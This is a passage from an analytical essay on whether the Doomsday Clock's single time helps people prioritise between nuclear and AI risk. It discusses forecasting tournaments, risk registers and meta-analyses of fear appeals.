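The hand can stay still while priorities change. Suppose world A gradually turns into world B over ten years. The nuclear powers sign new treaties and cut the nuclear risk from 1.0 to 0.4 percent, while more capable AI raises the AI risk from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. The total stays at 1.2 percent, so the board has no reason to move the hand. Newspapers would report ten years without change, although a sensible government would have moved much of its new spending from reducing nuclear risk to reducing AI risk. Readers of the full statements would learn that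 the nuclear risk had fallen and the AI risk had risen, but without estimates they would not know when AI had become the larger risk.

### Sandberg's "grab bag" objection

Sandberg, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the combined Clock in Live Science's *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?*, published in February 2016, just after the board had left the hand at three minutes to midnight. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that "such a grab bag of threats" had muddied the Clock's symbolism. Sandberg's own words were milder. He said that the Clock was "not an exact measure and it's also combining several things", and that it had perhaps been much easier to use when it covered only nuclear war.

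Sandberg also complained that a large collection of problems can paralyze people. Nuclear proliferation is hard enough to solve, and many people give up when asked to stop climate change too. He thought people do better with small tasks, such as adding safety devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident. This example is useful for prioritization because an engineer could work on such a device without knowing the total risk to civilization, or whether AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

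Sandberg also complained that the Bulletin did not explain how it factored in possible future risks such as AI. Ten years later, this is still largely true. He added that AI might be tremendously dangerous without the right safeguards, but "probably the best things you can imagine" with them. Few people expect similar benefits from nuclear weapons. Someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI therefore also has to consider what benefits would be lost by restricting it, and neither the Clock nor the statement includes an estimate of those.

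Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, used the same phrase in June 2026 for just one of the organization's subject areas, apparently without meaning it as a criticism. He told Salon that the Bulletin covers nuclear weapons, climate change and "this grab bag of disruptive technologies", which includes biology, AI and some nanotechnology.

Sandberg saw some value in such warnings. In his 2015 article, he wrote that the Clock measures the urgency its keepers feel, and he compared expert judgment about environmental limits to the children's game in which a player searching for a hidden object is told "warmer" or "colder." The hints help the player move in the right direction, although they do not reveal the distance. The comparison also shows the problem with combining threats, because a player looking for two objects who hears a single "colder" does not know which one is now farther away.

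### Does the Clock give AI too little weight or too much?

Liron Shapira has made the most detailed case that the Clock gives AI too little weight. In his interview with Holz, he put the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a nuclear war will kill at least half of humanity by then at about 20 percent. He also argued that the two dangers differ in kind. In his view, the world has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war in any one year and can keep getting by while it looks for a solution, but it would get no second attempt with a superintelligent system that nobody can switch off.

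Holz disagreed mainly about nuclear weapons. He thought humanity's chance of surviving the Cold War had probably been below 50%, so muddling through had been luck rather than a proven strategy. He also considered the nuclear danger "much more present" than the danger from AI. His reply weakens Shapira's contrast, but it does not show that a dollar spent on reducing nuclear risk would do more good than one spent on reducing AI risk.

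Earlier in the interview, Holz said of the threats in the statement, "We treat them all equally because they're all equally a concern." Taken literally, this conflicts with the board's published reasons, which put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. It also conflicts with Mecklin's remark to Salon that the board chose 85 seconds "in significant part" because it considered the nuclear risk extreme. Holz may have meant only that the board takes every threat seriously. But a reader who took his sentence as advice would divide money equally among the threats, which would be right only by coincidence.

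His personal estimates are more informative, but they don't allow a direct comparison either. He told Shapira that the chance of civilization ending from any cause, over roughly a century, was probably between 30 and 50 percent, and that he would be shocked if it was below 20. His figure of 10 or 20 percent for AI covers a shorter period and a different event, loss of control, which might not end civilization. Subtracting it from the overall figure would therefore not give his estimate for nuclear weapons and everything else.

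Critics have published very little arguing that the Clock gives AI too much weight. Those who consider talk of extinction a distraction have mostly attacked AI companies and the 2023 extinction statement. The Clock's conservative critics have concentrated on climate change, arms control and the Clock's lack of a method. Some writers want the Clock to cover even more threats. QOSHE's *Why the Doomsday Clock still underestimates the risk of civilisational collapse* (2026) argues that it leaves out many of the forces pushing civilization toward collapse. Adding these would make it even harder to tell how much AI had contributed to the time.

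There is also indirect evidence that the combined Clock blurs its message about nuclear weapons. The day before the 2026 announcement, Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of arms control organizations, called the Clock "probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world today", according to 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). The board had not used it to measure nuclear risk alone for 19 years. Journalists also explained the four-second move in different ways. Mawson (2026), in *AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight*, wrote on a South African technology site that the development of AI and its use in weapons had contributed to the move. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) mentions unregulated AI and mirror life but not nuclear weapons, although the article begins with them.

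All these readings have some basis in the statement. Someone who saw only the two headlines would conclude that the main news was about AI, but Mecklin, who edited the statement, emphasized nuclear weapons.

### The case for one signal

The Clock's large audience does not show that it directs attention to the right threat. People who defend the single time often start by citing how many people it reaches, as Mecklin did. Cirincione told 404 Media that others had tried to create similar symbols and none had come close.

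A stronger argument is that some measures would reduce several threats at once. Suppose better relations between the United States, Russia and China would cut both risks in the invented example by a tenth. The yearly risk would fall by 0.12 points in both world A and world B. A government deciding whether to pursue such a measure would not need to know which world it was in, because the benefit depends only on the total risk.

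The board thinks the real world is like this. In its 2026 statement, it blamed a "winner-takes-all great power competition" for undermining the cooperation needed to deal with every threat. Holz told Shapira that governments are tearing down the international arrangements they would need to deal with any of the dangers, and that guardrails on AI would be very hard to agree on during an arms race with China. He thinks doom is getting closer because the risks are growing while people's ability to deal with them is shrinking.

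The two threats also affect each other. Slovic and Lin argue that AI could make nuclear war more likely. If it does, a rule that keeps AI out of launch decisions would guard against both dangers, and an organization that ranked the two and ignored the lower one might overlook that rule. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported that the Vatican assembly urged world leaders to halt both arms races.

But many useful measures would reduce only one of the risks. The 凤凰网 article that reported Holz's comparison with the atom also lists differences between the technologies. Governments built the atomic bomb in secret, while private companies develop most AI and spread it much faster. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear technology, but AI has no equivalent agency. Washington and Moscow could halve their arsenals without making any company's AI system safer. New York's RAISE Act, which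 Holz mentioned, addresses only the safety of advanced AI, and the state could pass it without agreement from Russia or China.

Measures against one threat could make another worse. For example, a ban on selling advanced computer chips to China might slow the competition to build more powerful AI, but it might also make Chinese leaders less willing to discuss their nuclear weapons. Someone considering such a ban needs separate estimates of the two risks, because a combined estimate would be enough only if both risks moved in the same direction.

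Cooperation is also more a precondition for reducing these risks than a remedy for them, because American and Chinese leaders who agree to meet must still decide how many hours to spend on warheads and how many on AI. A single alarming time on the Clock might help bring them to the meeting, but it would not help them make that decision.

### What history can estimate

The alternative to one signal is a separate estimate for each threat. For nuclear war, history offers a rough start. Sandberg calculated a 1.4 percent chance per year from the fact that none had happened since 1945. His figure matches a standard rule that begins by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, the estimate is

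1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

Seventy years had passed by 2015, so the result was 1 in 72, or 1.4 percent. His uncertainty range ran from 0.036 to 5.1 percent, a factor of about 140. He warned that even this was misleadingly exact, because at least one of his assumptions was probably wrong.

The same rule gives a useless answer for AI. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, so the rule would put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 6, or 17 percent. That figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, because four years provide very little evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then director of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said more generally that there is "not a huge amount of data to go on" for events that are very rare or have never happened. In the same comment, which the centre republished, he said he still thought the Clock was valuable because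 of the scientific and geopolitical analysis behind it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Because history offers so little evidence, researchers have to rely on judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an unusually large attempt to gather such judgments systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

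*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone on 59 questions. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups and could change their answers. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise once more. The organizers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, they also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

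The table shows median forecasts for the period to 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in each row specialize in that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
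| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Which risk ranks first therefore depends on how bad an event has to be to count. The Clock's single time doesn't show which threshold applies, because midnight is undefined. People who speak for the Bulletin have described it both as the end of humanity and as something much less complete.

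The tournament's two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Their estimates of the nuclear danger were similar, but their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differed almost sixfold. If more research could settle the disagreement about AI, it might be worth funding before anyone moved a large budget.

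The organizers hoped that discussions combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups failed to converge. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12 percent.

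The tournament's participants may not have been typical either. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. About half of the experts dropped out. The nuclear and AI figures also come from different specialists, so the higher figure for AI catastrophe might reflect greater pessimism among AI specialists as well as a greater danger.

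*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This does not show which group is right. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case the better-informed experts deserve more trust, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety.

How a question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the questions before. Even an effect a thousand times smaller could reverse the ranking of two threats if it affected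 one estimate more than the other.

The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In 2025 the organizers checked 38 short-term questions whose answers had become known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

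But both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given the advances that did happen an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This is a reason to treat the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk with some suspicion, because more capable systems could do more harm. It does not show that the experts' 3 percent is correct, since a person can predict how quickly a technology will improve and still misjudge the chance that it will kill everyone.

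Even accurate forecasts of this kind would not be enough to set a budget, because they would give the likelihood of two catastrophes but not how much an inspection program or a new safety technique would change it. The institute would also have to ask, for example, how much lower the risk would be if governments adopted a particular treaty. Forecasters can answer such questions, but they would find their answers even harder to check.

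### Surveys and risk registers

Each year the World Economic Forum asks more than a thousand specialists which global risks they consider most serious. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published about two weeks before the Clock statement, the largest share of respondents chose economic confrontation between countries as the most likely cause of a global crisis that year, and the second-largest chose armed conflict between states. Respondents ranked harmful effects of AI 30th of 33 risks in severity over the next two years but fifth over the next ten.

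The Clock cannot show the difference between the two periods. A government that accepted the ranking might prioritize today's conflicts while starting long-term work on AI, because safety research and new institutions take years to develop. The board's yearly review focuses on changes since the last setting, which suits a sudden crisis better than a danger that respondents expect to grow for a decade.

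Sandberg noted of an earlier edition that the survey measures how concerned people are about the risks, and that they could be badly wrong about how large the risks are. It also covers harms far smaller than the end of civilization, such as a recession or job losses from AI. Nuclear danger is particularly hard to isolate in the results because the survey has one category for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and accidents and another for armed conflict between states, and a nuclear war would belong in both. The survey's AI and nuclear rankings therefore cannot be compared directly.

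Governments keep risk registers for the more practical purpose of preparing for emergencies. Britain's National Risk Register covers about 90 risks, including floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and describe what responders would need. Unlike the Clock, the register thus connects each threat to preparations that someone can fund.

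The British government's risk register works less well for comparing AI with nuclear war. The highest impact score begins at roughly a thousand deaths in Britain, so a severe industrial disaster and the destruction of the country could both score 5. The likelihood scores cover only the next two to five years, depending on the kind of risk. The register includes a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain, but the government discusses AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that it analyzes in a separate document, so the two do not appear on the same chart.

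Registers can also hide connections between threats, because officials assess most emergencies one at a time. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes several catalogues of possible crises and a 2023 report for the United Nations on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with other conditions. A government could borrow that approach by assessing AI and nuclear weapons separately and then together, so that two departments would not each leave the risk of a false alarm from an AI warning system to the other.

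## Whether a constant warning leads people to act

The Clock might persuade people to act on AI or nuclear risk even if it cannot help them choose between the two. The Bulletin has wanted this from the start. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker quotes a founder's aim "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality" and treats the Clock as a political stunt. But scaring people is defensible if the danger is real and fear makes them act sensibly.

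For that to work, people must notice the warning, believe the danger is real and become willing to act, and governments must then change their policies. Each step can happen without the next. Someone may read about the Clock every January and believe it without ever writing to a politician, and a government may ignore the people who do write.

### Attention, and where it goes

The strongest argument for the Clock is that it attracts attention. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a column dismissive of the Clock, concedes that every move of the hand triggers headlines around the world. Bell told 404 Media that more people were following the Clock than ever and that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up. She also asked whether scientists who only delivered a statement would have the same global reach. They probably wouldn't, but website traffic doesn't show what people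 believed or did after visiting.

The attention also may not go where the board directs it. In the 2026 main statement, the board discussed nuclear weapons first and gave them about twice as many words as AI. Of the headlines on nine articles about the 2026 setting, three mentioned AI and one mentioned nuclear weapons. The full headline of Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) listed nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, in the same order as the statement. Live Science's headline mentioned AI and mirror life, and Mawson's mentioned only AI. The other six named no particular danger, although the one on Common Dreams' *'85 Seconds to Midnight'* (2026) blamed President Trump.

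The articles' openings were closer to the statement. The University of Chicago listed expiring nuclear treaties first, then climate change, then AI and disinformation. Common Dreams gave nuclear bombs as its example of an existential threat, and Live Science began with nuclear weapons despite its headline. Levy's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) listed AI after climate change but before nuclear arms in the line below the headline. WRTV's local television report, *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), opened with the new time and a warning of "global disaster", without naming a cause.

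Nine articles are far too few to represent worldwide coverage. A plausible explanation for the difference, though, is that editors want something new for a headline, and nuclear weapons have been on the Clock since 1947. Someone who thinks the board underrates AI might welcome the extra attention, but it would be a side effect of how editors choose headlines.

### Belief under permanent alarm

Barasch objected in *Slate* in 2018 that a "permanent, blanket high-alert" helps neither policy nor science. Sandberg told Live Science in 2016 that people who constantly live on the edge of destruction may get used to threats that ought to frighten them. "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight," he said. Katherine Pandora, a historian of science at the University of Oklahoma, made the same point about whole generations. She argued that announcing an emergency prepares people to act at once,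 so asking them to sustain that feeling for decades is "a contradiction in terms". She thought it could also damage the relationship between experts and the public.

Repeated warnings do numb some people. 404 Media's reporter, who had followed the announcements for a decade, felt "numb and cynical" about them in 2026, but still believed in the danger and listed several reasons for fear. Cirincione, who still supports the Clock, feared that a setting so close to midnight would lose its power. But most people hear about the Clock for only a few minutes a year, so it is hardly a constant warning for them.

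Constant warnings can also lead to disbelief. A writer in The American Spectator, who had "grown weary of the warnings over the past five decades", concluded that they were political. The weariness is understandable, but five decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the warnings. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the world would still have about a 60 percent chance of avoiding one for 50 years.

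How well a permanent alarm works may also depend on the kind of danger. The historian Alex Wellerstein wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the Clock had been a powerful symbol for nuclear scares, which can arise within a week and fade within a year. He thought climate change might need a different symbol because it is not a sudden threat and offers no hope of a quick resolution. AI could pose either kind of danger. A false alarm from an AI warning system would be a sudden crisis, whereas companies and governments might lose control of advanced systems gradually.

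### What experiments with fear have found

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that uses fear to prompt action. In a typical experiment, researchers show one group a frightening message about a danger such as smoking and another group a milder message or none, then compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behavior.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations toward what the message recommended, a modest effect. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The researchers found no condition under which fear reliably backfired.

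In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. If the Clock works the same way, moving it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight would not make it more persuasive, though a clock time is much more abstract than the messages in these experiments.

Reassurance made more difference. Messages stating that people could take the recommended action or that it would work had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that stated neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated these two kinds of reassurance in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Messages explaining that the action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages without that information. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable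 difference, but this finding is less secure because only one of the experiments that deliberately varied the reassurance tested capability by itself. The two meta-analyses share an author and many experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

These results give some support to Sandberg's worry about paralysis. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear changed behavior most when people also had confidence in the remedy. Without that confidence, strong fear produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. A stricter 2013 analysis of six experiments that measured behavior found that a threat had an effect only when combined with strong reassurance. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 without reassurance, which suggests that frightening people usually still helps a little.

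The larger problem is that these findings may not apply to the Clock. About four-fifths of the comparisons in both of the larger meta-analyses concerned health, where people can protect themselves by getting a vaccine or using a condom. Nobody can avert a nuclear war so simply. For environmental messages, which are closer to the Clock's subjects, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but the range of uncertainty was wide, from almost zero to 0.45. Their meta-analysis also includes a 1965 experiment in which a threat to listeners' families had a large effect (0.84) and a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each of those comparisons had fewer than 30 participants, so the results are only suggestive.

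People's response may also depend on who is warning them. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, compared the Clock with a warning about AI from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It asked whether people should listen to "prophets shouting outside the gates" or to "the high priest who also runs the temple". Tannenbaum and colleagues suggested that a benevolent source might persuade people better than a self-interested one, but most of the experiments lacked enough detail to test this. The Bulletin does not sell AI, which should make its warning more credible, although people who consider the Bulletin partisan will discount this.

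### Repeated warnings and unwanted reactions

Most of these experiments do not resemble a warning repeated every January, but at least three in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared one exposure with several. In a 1969 experiment, the effect was 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. In a 1973 experiment, it was 0.22 after one, 0.06 after two and slightly negative after three. In a 1977 experiment, the more frightening message did worse than the milder one from the start, and worse still with repetition. All three results are consistent with warnings losing their effect when repeated, but each comparison had 60 participants or fewer, and none of the experiments lasted for decades.

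Fear can also produce responses other than the recommended action. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American in 2018, argued that the Clock encourages fatalism by suggesting that history is heading toward disaster. It added that widespread belief that a nation is under threat makes a preemptive attack easier for leaders to carry out and for the public to accept. As an example of exaggerated coverage, it cited a British tabloid's illustration of a North Korean nuclear strike on London, a strike that was apparently impossible at the time.

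The essay offered no data showing that the Clock had made anyone more willing to accept war. But the finding that fear appeals do not backfire does not refute the essay, because that finding concerns whether people moved toward the recommended action, and they might have moved toward a dangerous one as well. A voter frightened by AI might demand safety rules, or might decide that the country must build the most powerful systems before a rival does.

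### Has the Clock changed policy?

Neither side offers much direct evidence about the Clock's effects. Bell, Cirincione, Sandberg and Pandora gave reporters their impressions but cited no survey or experiment on what people believed or did after hearing about it. Cirincione said the Clock had "a proven track record", but the success he described was its popularity as a symbol. An essay in Salon (2023) observed that the Clock had not inspired large protests. The lack of protests counts against one kind of influence, but a warning could also work by persuading a few officials.

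The Clock's history is a poor guide to whether its warnings lead people to act, because the Bulletin moves the hand in response to policy, as it did after the 1963 test ban treaty. The Clock and nuclear policy would therefore change together even if the Clock had no influence on leaders.

Events since January 2026 are equally hard to interpret. New START expired nine days after the Clock announcement, and in September Trump and Xi reached an agreement on human control of AI that partly met the board's request. It would be wrong to blame the Clock for the treaty's expiry, which was already due, or to credit it with the agreement, since Biden and Xi had made a similar one in 2024.

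An experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the Clock, the board's statement without it, both, or an unrelated article. Some weeks later, they could ask participants what they believed and whether they had contacted a politician. The results would not show whether politicians listened, but they would help settle a disagreement between Bell, who thinks people respond to the symbol, and Pandora, who thinks the research and analysis behind it are the real tools for mobilizing discussion.

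### What readers could do about AI

The board's 2026 warning about AI is weak as a fear appeal. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how likely it was to affect the audience had an average effect of 0.39. Messages that stressed neither had an effect of 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The board spelled out the danger from mirror life, but it began its technology section, under the heading "a wide array of potential threats", with AI investment, errors and public debate rather than how AI might harm the reader.

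The board's requests on AI are also less specific than those on arms control. The arms control request in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' main statement includes refraining from explosive nuclear tests, which other countries can check. On military AI, the board named three countries but did not say what their "meaningful guidelines" should contain. On AI and biological weapons, it asked "the international community" for "meaningful measures", so no particular government is responsible. It would be hard to tell when either request on AI had been met, although the request for new arms talks is vague too.

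Ordinary readers can do hardly any of what the board requested. Presidents and their officials would have to carry out the requests on arms control and military AI. Legislatures could regulate biological uses of AI, but the board named no law for them to pass. The board did not address AI companies, which can strengthen their safeguards without waiting for a treaty. Only the climate request is addressed to a legislature that many readers could lobby, the US Congress. The board wrote one sentence for citizens in general, telling them to insist that their leaders act. In 2019, by contrast, the Bulletin presented its statement as a framework that citizens could use to organize and respond.

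Ball wrote in the New Statesman that the Clock was "certainly not empowering". The experiments suggest it could be more empowering if it recommended a single act. Fear appeals that did so had twice the average effect (0.43) of those that recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21). Insisting that leaders act is an ongoing task, but a reader can ask a representative to support a particular bill in one letter. Such a request would also fit Sandberg's advice to give people smaller steps.

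The board could also explain why it expects its proposals to work. It can do this more easily for arms control, where it can point to the large cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. It has almost no successes to cite for military AI guidelines, and it should not claim any merely to make its warning more persuasive.
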